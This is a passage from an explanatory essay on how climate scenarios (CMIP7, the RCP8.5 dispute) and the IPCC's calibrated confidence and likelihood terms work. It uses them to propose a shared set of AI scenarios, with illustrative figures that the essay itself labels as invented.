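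The process was still slow. Teams began preparing the emissions data for this round in 2015, and climate groups finished their runs in 2020, when the first five years of the period they were projecting had already passed. Impact studies came later still, so the IPCC's working group on impacts could make only limited use of them.

Planning for the seventh and current phase of CMIP began at a meeting in Reading in June 2023. About 80 people from around the world joined an advisory group, and drafts went through several reviews. According to ScenarioMIP (2026), the project that coordinates the scenarios, seven teams with integrated assessment models took part. Several models produced a version of each scenario, and the organisers chose one as the "marker" for climate modellers to use. They released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026.

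The full climate simulations are still under way. In the meantime, Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, has run all seven through a simple climate model:

| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Warming in 2100 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
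| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Fast enough cuts to make warming below 2°C likely | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of carbon dioxide | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Cuts that exceed 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

In earlier rounds, every climate model received the same carbon dioxide concentrations. This time, most groups will start from emissions and use their models to calculate how much carbon dioxide forests and oceans absorb. The results will probably vary more, because they will include uncertainty about this absorption, which the old method left out.

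### Why the scenarios carry no probabilities

Each range in the table holds only if people emit what the scenario assumes. To get the overall chance of passing 3°C, someone would also need to know how likely each scenario is:

P(above 3°C) = sum over all scenarios of P(scenario) × P(above 3°C in that scenario)

Climate modellers estimate the probability of an outcome under each scenario, but they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of passing 3°C is 70% in a high scenario, 40% in a medium one and 5% in a low one. The overall chance depends on how likely each scenario is, and physics can't be used to determine the right weights. Someone who weights the scenarios at 10%, 60% and 30% gets an overall chance of about 33%. Someone with more faith in governments might choose 5%, 35% and 60%, and get about 21%.

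The 2000 scenarios were published without probabilities, despite pressure to name at least a "most likely" case. Their developers argued that a probability would be misleading because people respond to what they expect to happen. Van Vuuren and colleagues give a more practical reason. Some researchers have produced probabilities for emissions, but only by making choices that many of their colleagues don't share. Van Vuuren and colleagues therefore require only that each scenario in their project be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible chance of happening. They still make a rough judgement of probability, since they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

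Without official weights, users tend to invent their own. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and longtime critic of climate scenarios, notes in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the IPCC's range for sea-level rise across all scenarios, 0.28 to 1.01 metres, is not a probability range, but that most readers will take it for one. People make a similar mistake with RCP8.5, which its developers chose to represent roughly the top tenth of scenarios in the 2007 literature. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this did not give it a 10% chance, because nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely. The models in an ensemble are not designed to be equally likely either.

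*Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* acknowledges that experts have no consensus on the odds, but assigns probabilities to emissions anyway because poorly calibrated projections lead to poor decisions about risk. Leaving out probabilities seems wiser for 2100, because no forecaster has a track record over such a long period. Forecasters do have a track record for AI over a year or two, so assessors could publish a panel's odds for that period alongside a set of scenarios, under the panel's name.

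### The dispute over the highest-emission scenario

RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, became the most disputed inputs in climate science. Under RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use increases fivefold by 2100. Pielke (2026) charges in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* that researchers treated this extreme case as where the world was heading.

RCP8.5 accounted for more than half of the mentions of RCPs in the US government's 2018 climate assessment and nearly 60% in the IPCC's special report on the ocean and ice. In early 2020, researchers were publishing about 20 studies a day that used it.

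Pielke blames the decision to set the forcing before the storylines, which left nobody responsible for checking whether a plausible society could produce that forcing. He calls this a "plausibility vacuum". RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways without climate policies, so anyone who wanted a scenario without them had to use it. The four pathways came from four different models with different assumptions about population and technology, and their designers had warned against using the highest as a reference for the others. The 2018 US assessment nevertheless used RCP8.5 as the reference and treated RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy, so part of the apparent benefit of policy may have been a difference between the two models. Later, dozens of studies combined RCP8.5 with the storyline of regional rivalry, a pairing that the SSPs' developers had flagged as implausible.

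In *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt defends the scenario as a stress test. He points out that a climate model's output depends on the gases and not on the politics behind them. Researchers looking for tipping points need runs that go far enough to reach them. When the IPCC wanted to describe a world 3 or 4°C warmer, only SSP5-8.5 had runs from enough models to average. High forcing can also make up for models that respond too weakly. One comparison of ice-sheet models found that none melted Greenland as fast as observed, even under RCP8.5.

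Pielke and Schmidt agree about more than their tone suggests. Pielke accepts that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses. Schmidt concedes that banks and consultants have treated climate projections as predictions, and that adaptation planners have often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely outcome. Both want updates much more often than once a decade. They disagree mostly about how much harm the misuse did and who is responsible for it. The evidence supports both Pielke's claim that the misuse was widespread and Schmidt's claim that climate researchers still need high scenarios.

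Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent trends. Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* describes the wide attention this drew, including a post by President Trump that read "GOOD RIDDANCE". Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, argue that the scenario was always a worst case and that the world has also made real progress. Current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues attribute roughly 0.7°C of this difference to better technology and policy, by comparing current policies with the average of older scenarios without climate policy. The remaining 1°C of warming was unlikely from the start. They stress that the 0.7°C is only an estimate, because nobody can know what would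 have happened otherwise.

The new set still has a high scenario, called High, but it has about half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 (about 3,820 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, compared with about 7,600 billion). Its designers say it is neither business as usual nor a reference for the other scenarios. The set no longer includes a scenario without climate policy. People who need a benchmark can use Medium, which assumes that the policies of 2025 stay unchanged, though its designers warn that it isn't a "most likely" case either. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, expects some users to ignore the warning about High.

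### The AI scenarios that exist

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes three ways AI could develop up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy run short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate sharply, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research.

These paths draw on work at the OECD. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress, using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI systems on human abilities such as language, vision and problem-solving. The OECD paper and the safety report come from overlapping groups. Hobbs and colleagues thank Bengio and several of the safety report's writers for their help, and the OECD says its paper contributed to the safety report. Climate scenarios also come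 from a small group. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke reports that 16 of the 29 people behind the new climate data work at two European institutes. However, dozens of outsiders reviewed that design in public before anyone ran it.

*AI 2027* tells one detailed story about a fictional company, with two possible endings. The story is a best guess about the future, and its authors have scored it as a forecast. It describes the pace of events mainly by how many times faster AI makes AI research.

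Governments and think tanks have added more:

- GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, has five scenarios called Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They cover security, geopolitics, the economy and society as well as AI's capabilities.
- The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its scenarios from advances in AI and trends in the supply of skilled workers.
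- CFG's *The future of AI*, from a European think tank, has five scenarios that run from a new "AI winter", a period of little progress, to an intelligence explosion. CFG follows factors such as the availability of computing power and competition between organisations.

All of these scenarios can help people think, and officials can use any of them to test a policy. GO-Science hopes its scenarios will be a "shared baseline" across the British government, and the OECD offers its own as a baseline for analysing later developments. But the two sets use different variables, so they don't provide a common baseline.

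Suppose an economist estimates job losses in one of the World Economic Forum's futures, and an engineer estimates electricity demand in GO-Science's Take-Off. A minister cannot combine the results, because the two researchers may have assumed very different amounts of AI. A reader cannot convert a level on the OECD's scales into a multiple of research speed or a share of jobs, so similar names such as "Accelerated" and "Take-Off" do not show that two scenarios match. Mixing the scenarios risks repeating the mistake of the studies that paired RCP8.5 with the wrong storyline.

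### What could play the part of emissions

Emissions work well as the link between research communities because a tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect on the climate wherever people emit it. Climate modellers can use the total without knowing which country burned the coal or why. Governments can also reduce their emissions.

Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI. It comes in units that can be added up, and governments can influence it through chip exports and power supplies. But the same amount achieves more each year as developers improve their methods, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has no such trend. If methods became three times as efficient every year, one unit of computing in 2028 would achieve what nine units did in 2026. There is also no physics linking computing to capability as there is linking emissions to warming.

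Capability is further down the chain, like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. It doesn't determine the harm or benefit by itself, because a very capable model might stay inside one company or do half the office work in a country. Adoption is therefore a third variable, comparable to the number of people living on a flood plain.

No single number could serve as the shared input to AI scenarios in the way emissions do for climate, so an AI scenario would have to specify all three. The RCPs did something similar by giving climate modellers greenhouse gas concentrations, so that they did not have to calculate them from emissions. As with the RCPs, results would vary less than they should, because groups would not calculate these inputs themselves. Once several groups can calculate capability from computing with some success, organisers could specify only the computing and let each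 group work out the rest.

The rule against counting effects twice needs more care in AI. Climate modellers can leave climate damage out of their storylines because it affects emissions only slowly. But AI companies can spend this year's revenue on next year's computers, and their models already help with research, so scenario designers would have to include both effects in the capability path. They could still leave out effects on jobs and security for other researchers to calculate.

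### A small set of AI scenarios, as an illustration

The figures below are invented to show how a shared set of scenarios could work. The scenarios combine three capability paths with two policy settings and run from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028.

The starting time horizon is 40 hours, about one working week, which is what the best models could manage in November. It doubles every 12 months on the slower path, every 6 months on the continued path and every 3 months on the accelerated path. After two years it has grown 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold, respectively. This set of scenarios stops at 2028 because, at the same rate, the accelerated path would reach 65,536 times the starting horizon by 2030, or about 1,300 working years.

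In the "current rules" scenario, the laws of December 2026 stay in place and companies release each model immediately. In the "audit first" scenario, outsiders must examine every frontier model for six months before its release. Adoption is the share of paid working hours in which AI does the task, and it starts at 3%.

| Scenario | Computing in use (2026 = 1) | Time horizon, best internal model | Time horizon, best public model | Adoption |
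|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, current rules | 2 | 160 hours | 160 hours | 5% |
| Slower, audit first | 1.5 | 160 hours | 113 hours | 4% |
| Continued, current rules | 4 | 640 hours | 640 hours | 10% |
| Continued, audit first | 3 | 640 hours | 320 hours | 7% |
| Accelerated, current rules | 8 | 10,240 hours | 10,240 hours | 20% |
| Accelerated, audit first | 6 | 10,240 hours | 2,560 hours | 12% |

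The same six-month delay divides the public time horizon by 1.4 on the slower path, by 2 on the continued path and by 4 on the accelerated one. An audit study that assumed only one pace of progress would not show this difference.

Energy researchers would start from the computing column. If AI used 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026 and chips became twice as efficient, AI on the continued path would need 200 terawatt-hours a year under current rules and 150 with audits.

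Labour economists would use the scenario's figure for adoption. If that figure were 10% of working hours, it would equal the work of 10 million people in a country with 100 million full-time workers. One group might assume that a fifth of that work would turn into lost jobs and report 2 million, while another might assume three-fifths and report 6 million. Because both started from the same 10%, the whole difference would come from their assumptions about the labour market.

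Security researchers would look at both time horizons. If current rules continue, the best public model could more often than not complete an attack that takes a skilled person 500 hours. With audits, only a company's internal model could, so protection would depend on preventing theft and misuse inside the company. The researchers would also have to adjust for real targets being messier than METR's tasks.

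A government could now compare the two policies under the same assumptions, which the existing scenario sets don't allow. On the continued path, audits would save 50 terawatt-hours, reduce job losses to between 1.4 and 4.2 million and keep one kind of attack away from the public, but the models' benefits would grow more slowly.

The table also lacks a plausibility check, since nobody has tested whether eight times the computing could produce a three-month doubling. At least two modelling groups should have to reproduce each path from stated supplies of chips, power and money before others use it. Candidates for this work include Epoch AI's GATE, which links investment in computing to automation and economic growth, and the AI Futures Project's model of AI research. The organisers should also state each scenario's purpose in the data file. The accelerated path would be labelled a "stress test",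 and the continued path under current rules would be labelled the benchmark.

A shared starting point is just as important. METR estimated that the best model in early 2026 had a time horizon of 12 hours. If one group started from that figure while the others started from 40 hours, its projected time horizon would be less than a third of theirs on every path.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

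One concern about publishing probabilities for the 2000 climate scenarios was that people would react to them. The same problem applies to AI forecasts, over a much shorter period. Companies decide how many data centres to build partly from how quickly they expect AI to improve, so a widely believed forecast of fast progress can help to bring it about. Something similar happened in the chip industry after Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Manufacturers came to plan their research around his trend, which helped to keep it going.

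A warning can help prevent the outcome it forecasts. If a forecast of dangerous models persuades a government to require audits, the danger may never appear, and critics will say that the forecasters exaggerated. This makes forecasts harder to score. Some of the gap between RCP8.5 and today's projections exists because governments subsidised solar power and buyers brought down its cost, and that part of the gap is not a failure by the people who warned about coal.

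Scenarios deal with part of this problem by making policy an input. In the illustration above, if the government introduces audits in 2027, an assessor can later compare events with the "audit first" rows. The forecast would then be conditional, for example "with six-month audits, the best public model will have a time horizon of 320 hours", and a change in policy alone would not make it wrong. The other rows would remain untested, since the world follows only one course. Scenarios also can't cover every reaction to them. A company that reads the accelerated path may decide to raise more money, and no scenario set would have a row for that.

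Assessors can publish the whole set of scenarios together, so that the most exciting one doesn't circulate alone as RCP8.5 did. Keeping the scenarios secret would be a poor solution, because investors and companies make their own forecasts, and secrecy would only leave governments worse informed than the companies they regulate.

### Choosing policies that hold up across scenarios

A decision-maker who has six scenarios and no probabilities still has to choose a policy. Researchers call this deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The usual method, making a forecast and then picking the best policy for it, works badly here and gives advisers a reason to sound surer than they are. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* describes methods that start from the policy and look for the conditions in which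 it would fail.

In robust decision making, analysts run a proposed policy through a simulation hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. They then use a search program to look for the few assumptions that best separate the failures from the successes. They revise the policy to cope with the conditions in which it failed and run it again. If they use probabilities, they generally do so at the end, when only a few options remain. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to find ways to make Colorado River water supplies less vulnerable.

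One simple way to compare options is by regret, the extra cost of an option compared with the best one in the same future. Suppose a government is preparing for job losses and has estimated the total cost of three options in billions of dollars. These figures are invented too:

| Option | Slower | Continued | Accelerated | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 40 | 20 |
| Retrain workers widely now | 15 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
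| Start small and expand on a signal | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |

Waiting is best if progress slows, and wide retraining is best if it accelerates. The small scheme is close to the best option in every scenario, so it is the robust choice for a government that does not know which future is more likely. People who are sure of one future will rightly disagree. Regret also depends on which scenarios are in the table, and a government could make almost any option look good by leaving out a scenario in which that option does badly. This is harder to do with a shared set of scenarios that somebody else has chosen.

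The third option is an adaptive pathway, in which planners decide in advance what to monitor and when to change the plan. For example, a coastal plan might work until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres. Planners would use the scenarios to estimate the earliest and latest dates this could happen, so that they can start on the next defence early enough to finish it before it is needed. Flood managers in the Netherlands and New Zealand have used this approach.

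This approach works only if there is enough time between the signal and the harm. Suppose the government agrees to expand its retraining scheme when AI does 8% of paid work. If adoption grows at a steady rate on the accelerated path, it reaches 8% after about a year and 20% a year after that. A legislature that needs 18 months to approve the money would act too late. If the delay raised the cost of the small scheme from 24 to 38 billion dollars, its largest regret would be 18 billion, and wide retraining now would become the more robust choice. Dutch engineers may have decades to monitor sea level, but a government on the accelerated path would have to pass the law and set aside the money before the signal arrived.

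## How the IPCC words confidence and likelihood

A government that plans to act when the sea has risen by 30 centimetres needs to know how sure scientists are about when that will happen. IPCC reports express this in calibrated language, a set of terms with fixed meanings on two scales. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and grades how well the evidence supports a finding. The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probability, so "likely" means a chance of 66 to 100%.

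The IPCC took about twenty years to settle on these scales. In its first report, only the physical scientists used formal terms for uncertainty. By the fourth, in 2007, each working group expressed uncertainty in its own way. According to *Annex A* to the IPCC's later guidance, the physical scientists mostly gave likelihoods, the mitigation group graded evidence and agreement, and the impacts group mixed confidence with likelihood. Confidence was also defined numerically at the time, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, so it was hard to tell apart from a likelihood.

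In 2010, after the error about Himalayan glaciers, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It advised authors not to use the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to vaguely defined outcomes. The IPCC's guidance note that November made confidence purely qualitative, and authors used the note for the Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports.

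### From evidence to a graded finding

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes a procedure in which each chapter's authors agree on how they will reach a collective view before they judge any findings. The note also suggests that they each write down their own assessment before discussing it, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Authors also tend to stay too close to the values in earlier reports.

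They then judge the evidence for the finding by its type (such as measurements, theory, model results or expert judgement), its amount, its quality and its consistency. The evidence is strongest when several independent lines of good research point the same way. The authors sum it up as limited, medium or robust. Separately, they judge the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. Together these two judgements form a grid, which determines what the authors may report:

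| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability, if possible | Confidence or a probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability, if possible |
| Low agreement | Only the words for evidence and agreement | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability, if possible |

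Confidence rises towards the top right of the grid, but the note gives no formula for it, so two teams could both find "medium evidence, high agreement" and choose different confidence levels. Authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only in areas of major concern, and explain their reasons for including them.

Authors don't always follow the grid. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment. Only 12% of the experts declined to give a confidence level to a finding with low agreement and low evidence, although the note tells them to use only the summary words in that case. The experts also gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement. Kause and colleagues suggest this may be because the note explains how to judge evidence but gives little guidance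 on judging agreement.

#### When a probability is justified

The authors add a likelihood only if they can support a probability. The note distinguishes six states of knowledge, which a projection of rainfall in some region can illustrate:

- If the authors can't tell whether rainfall will rise or fall, they describe the evidence and agreement and assign no confidence level.
- If they know that it will rise but not by how much, they give a confidence level where they can.
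- They do the same if they know only the order of magnitude of the change.
- If they can give a range, they add a likelihood or probability for it when possible, and otherwise only a confidence level.
- If they can estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a rise of more than 10%, they use a likelihood word.
- If they have a full probability distribution, they publish it or a set of its percentiles.

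In the last two cases, their confidence should be high or very high, so they don't have to state it. When an IPCC report says "likely" without giving a confidence level, it therefore implies at least high confidence.

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms and three extra ones, marked here with an asterisk, which authors may use when appropriate:

| Term | Probability | Opposite term | Probability |
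|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% | | |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | | |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is likely, very likely and extremely likely, and authors should choose the most informative term. The boundaries are also "fuzzy", so authors don't have to settle whether a chance is 65% or 67%. "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half, and authors must not use it to say that they don't know. If they have more exact figures, such as 90 to 95%, the note recommends giving those instead of any of the words.

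Authors can state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, when the evidence is overwhelming. They should also write a "traceable account" of each key finding, explaining in the chapter how they weighed the evidence and agreement. A reader who doubts the wording in the summary can then look up the reasons for it.

### One finding, word by word

The Sixth Assessment Report's finding on climate sensitivity uses most of this vocabulary in two sentences. In *Summary for Policymakers*, Allan, Arias and colleagues give a "very likely range" for equilibrium climate sensitivity of 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence). Their best estimate is 3°C, with a "likely range" of 2.5 to 4°C (high confidence).

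The finding opens by citing "multiple lines of evidence". A footnote lists climate physics, the records of recent and ancient climates, and "emergent constraints". These constraints are relationships that hold across many climate models between something people can observe, such as the behaviour of certain clouds, and the model's sensitivity. Consistent results from independent lines generally make the evidence more robust, which tends to raise confidence.

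"Equilibrium" means that the figure is the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, not a forecast for 2100 or any other year.

A "likely range" has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. The remaining chance, up to about a third, is split between values above and below the range, but the term doesn't specify how. If the split is even, the chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4°C, the top of its likely range, is up to about one in six.

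The "very likely range" is wider because it must contain the true value with a probability of at least 90%. The IPCC treats it as the 5th to 95th percentile, so there is about a 5% chance that the sensitivity is below 2°C and about a 5% chance that it is above 5°C. The Fifth Assessment Report had called a sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", which allowed for a chance of up to 10%.

The two ends of the climate sensitivity range carry different levels of confidence because the record of past warming is better at ruling out a very low sensitivity than a very high one. Small particles from pollution have cooled the planet, but scientists know only roughly by how much. Allan and colleagues estimate that human influences other than greenhouse gases, mainly these particles, had a cooling effect of between 0 and 0.8°C by 2010–2019. If the true figure is near 0.8°C, greenhouse gases must have caused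 more warming than was measured, and the climate must be more sensitive than the measured warming suggests.

Strictly speaking, the upper end breaks the rules. Under the IPCC's annex, authors should assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high, and here it is medium. But omitting the confidence level would have been worse, because under the guidance note that would have implied at least high confidence in the 5°C limit, which the authors did not have. An example in the same report's first chapter originally gave the same ranges without confidence levels, until the IPCC replaced it with the summary's wording.

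### What "high confidence" adds to "likely"

Attaching one expression of certainty to another seems odd. If scientists have only medium confidence that something is likely, it might seem more honest to simply state a lower probability.

Two outcomes can be equally likely even when one estimate rests on much stronger evidence. The chance of rolling anything but a six on a die is five in six, or 83%, and centuries of experience with dice support that number. Suppose doctors also put the chance that a new drug works at 83%, after a trial with a dozen patients. Both outcomes are "likely" on the IPCC's scale, but another dozen patients could easily move the drug's figure to 60%, while another dozen rolls would not change anyone's mind about the die. The confidence level conveys roughly this difference, which might not matter to someone who had to bet immediately but would matter to someone who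 could wait for a larger trial.

Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some IPCC authors regarded confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate. In *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three special reports that followed the Fifth Assessment, Janzwood notes continuing criticism that the differences between the IPCC's scales are unclear.

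#### Dethier's reading

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, finds that the IPCC's likelihoods don't all measure the same thing. Some come from classical statistics, as do the error bars on benchmark scores. A classical 90% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value 90% of the time. Other likelihoods come from Bayesian statistics, in which researchers update a prior estimate with data. A Bayesian 90% interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given that prior estimate.

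IPCC authors sometimes combine Bayesian and classical estimates in one finding. For the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019, they relied on three studies. A Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17°C, a classical one gave 0.92 to 1.30°C, and the third gave 0.94 to 1.22°C. The authors chose 0.8 to 1.3°C, the smallest range in tenths of a degree that covered all three. Each study had given a 90% range, which would count as "very likely", but the authors called the combined range only "likely".

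The IPCC had used the same method in 2013, when it explained that it lowered the likelihood to allow for "residual sources of uncertainty". Statistical methods depend on simplifications, and research groups in this field handle errors in the climate models in different, imperfect ways. Dethier proposes a "thin" reading of the resulting "likely", as a score between 0 and 1 for how well a claim fits the evidence, by the best method the authors had. The term does not express a long-run frequency or anybody's degree of belief.

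IPCC authors can then use confidence and likelihood for different purposes. If they know that a study left out something that would weaken its result, they can lower the likelihood. If they can't tell whether the omission weakens or strengthens the result, they should keep the likelihood unchanged and express their doubt through the confidence level. Dethier acknowledges that actual reports only sometimes follow this pattern.

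On this reading, an engineer who multiplies the IPCC's probability of a flood by the expected damage is treating a thin score as a real probability, and Dethier warns against doing this without extreme care. The warning would apply even if the IPCC used only one kind of statistics, because the simplifications would remain.

#### Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's reading

The philosophers Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill are more interested in how people could use the two scales to make decisions. They start from the fact that scientists can be more confident in a wider, less precise range. For example, the same evidence might give a team medium confidence that the yearly chance of a certain flood is 2 to 4%, but high confidence only that it is 1 to 8%.

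Decision-makers can use the confidence level to choose a range of probabilities that is reliable enough for what is at stake. A council deciding where to put a car park could accept medium confidence and plan for a probability of 2 to 4%. The builders of a nuclear power station should insist on high confidence and plan for any probability up to 8%.

Kause and colleagues see some tension between this idea and their survey results, because experts gave wider ranges for "likely" with medium confidence than with high confidence, and the wider ranges matched the official definition less often. But the survey counted a range as correct only if it fell entirely within the official one, which is harder for a wide range. The experts may also have been making the same trade-off by widening a range they had been told to trust less.

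Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's approach would require IPCC authors to give at least two ranges at different levels of confidence. The finding on climate sensitivity doesn't meet this requirement, because its wider range has a higher likelihood than the narrower one but no higher confidence, and lower confidence at the upper end. Dethier's account therefore describes current reports better, while Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's is a proposal for making them more useful to decision-makers.

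### What people take the words to mean

David Budescu and colleagues tested the likelihood words on more than 10,000 members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages. The participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors intended. In every country, people tended to place the words closer to 50% than the IPCC does, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable.

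This error is large enough to matter for decisions. "Very likely" means that a finding has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. A reader who takes it to mean 70% likely will put that chance at 30%, which is at least three times too high.

Budescu and colleagues also tested sentences with the numbers printed beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". People then gave estimates closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the terms. The improvement was consistent across countries and languages, which makes adding the numbers one of the best-supported recommendations in this field. IPCC authors still mostly define the terms in a footnote or a table near the front of a report. Few readers are likely to turn back to it, and journalists often quote the words without explaining them.

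#### The experts' own answers

Experts on climate change also have trouble with the scale. For their survey in 2018, Kause and colleagues asked contributors to IPCC reports to give a lower and an upper probability for several expressions. The share of answers that fell within the official range was never more than half:

| Expression | Official range | Answers within that range |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
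| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

Officially, the confidence level doesn't change what the likelihood word means, but the experts moved their probability estimates towards 50% when they saw "medium confidence". A reader who does this counts the same doubt twice if the IPCC has already lowered the likelihood to account for it, as it did for human-caused warming.

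Of the 346 people who opened the survey, many skipped questions, and those who answered may not be typical. A substantial number may also have been new to the IPCC. Even so, nearly everyone who took part was a specialist with access to the official table. The article itself gives the wrong range for two terms, with "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 10% and "very likely" as 66 to 100%. Even people who study the scale can mix up its terms, so a busy minister can hardly be expected to remember them.

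Mastrandrea and colleagues mention evidence that people interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the consequences would be. They also advise authors to consider giving both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Printing the number gives every reader the same probability to start from, but it doesn't remove these effects.

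### Whether the wording is too cautious

Some critics think the scale makes climate science sound less certain than it is. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment Report. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The average confidence was medium. The most extreme terms, such as "virtually certain", did not make up more than 8% of the total in any part of the text compared.

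They call this tone "remarkably conservative", given the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate, and blame three causes:

- **The guidance note.** It encourages authors to discuss improbable but serious outcomes, which by definition receive low probabilities. It also lets them state the firmest findings as facts, without a term that anyone could count.
- **The subject.** One well-established effect often has several possible causes, each less certain than the effect. The Fifth Assessment Report stated as a fact that the total change in the Earth's energy balance since the Industrial Revolution was positive. It then listed ten influences on that balance, of which only four had high or very high confidence.
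- **Political pressure.** Opponents of climate policy look for mistakes, so authors have a reason to choose cautious words. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite a comparison with reports by a group that the Heartland Institute, an American think tank opposed to climate regulation, had organised. The IPCC's language was much more cautious and less emotional.

The first two causes weaken the charge more than they support it. If authors leave their most certain findings unmarked and grade every uncertain detail, the average grade will be medium however strong the main conclusion is. The count shows how the report reads, but not that any particular "likely" should have been "very likely". The comparison with the Heartland group doesn't show that pressure caused the caution, since careful scientists would probably write more soberly than campaigners even without pressure.

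A better test would be to check graded findings against later evidence, as forecasters do with their predictions. If authors use "likely" for chances between 66 and 90% and judge well, roughly 80 out of 100 such findings should hold up. If 98 do, the wording was too cautious. Many climate findings concern the end of this century, so the full test will take a long time, but researchers could already apply it to claims about the past and present that later data have confirmed or overturned.

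Individual cases show both overstatement and excessive caution. The false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 was labelled "very likely", which made it look precisely assessed. The Fourth Assessment Report left possible rapid ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica out of its sea-level estimates because it could not be assessed well enough. The report mentioned the omission, but a planner who looked only at the numbers would have underestimated the risk. That kind of caution does more harm than a slightly weak adjective, and the 2010 note responded by urging authors to report the extremes of a range as well as the middle.

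Herrando-Pérez and colleagues suggest giving established facts their own label at the top of the scale. This would be easy to do and would correct an imbalance, because the IPCC currently highlights uncertain findings in italics and leaves certain ones in ordinary type. IPCC authors would still have to defend the new label against governments that wanted a weaker one.

### Delegates and the fixed vocabulary

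Some of the government delegates who approve each summary have learned to use the guidance note in bargaining. *Uncertainty* (O'Reilly, 2022), another chapter of the book edited by De Pryck and Hulme, describes the online session that approved the Sixth Assessment Report's physical science summary in the summer of 2021. Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged wording that did not come from the official scales, including "unequivocally" in the main statement on human influence. The report's authors defended that word as a statement of fact. The summary kept "unequivocal", but the delegates agreed to refer to the warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" rather than of the climate system.

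In another sentence, Saudi Arabia wanted to keep "main driver" rather than "dominant driver", arguing that "dominant" was not calibrated language. The published summary uses "main driver" and defines it in a footnote as the cause of more than half of a change.

German delegates, by contrast, wanted stronger wording. They asked why it was only "virtually certain", and not a fact, that the land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The authors replied that natural swings could hide the difference in the near term, and kept the qualifier.

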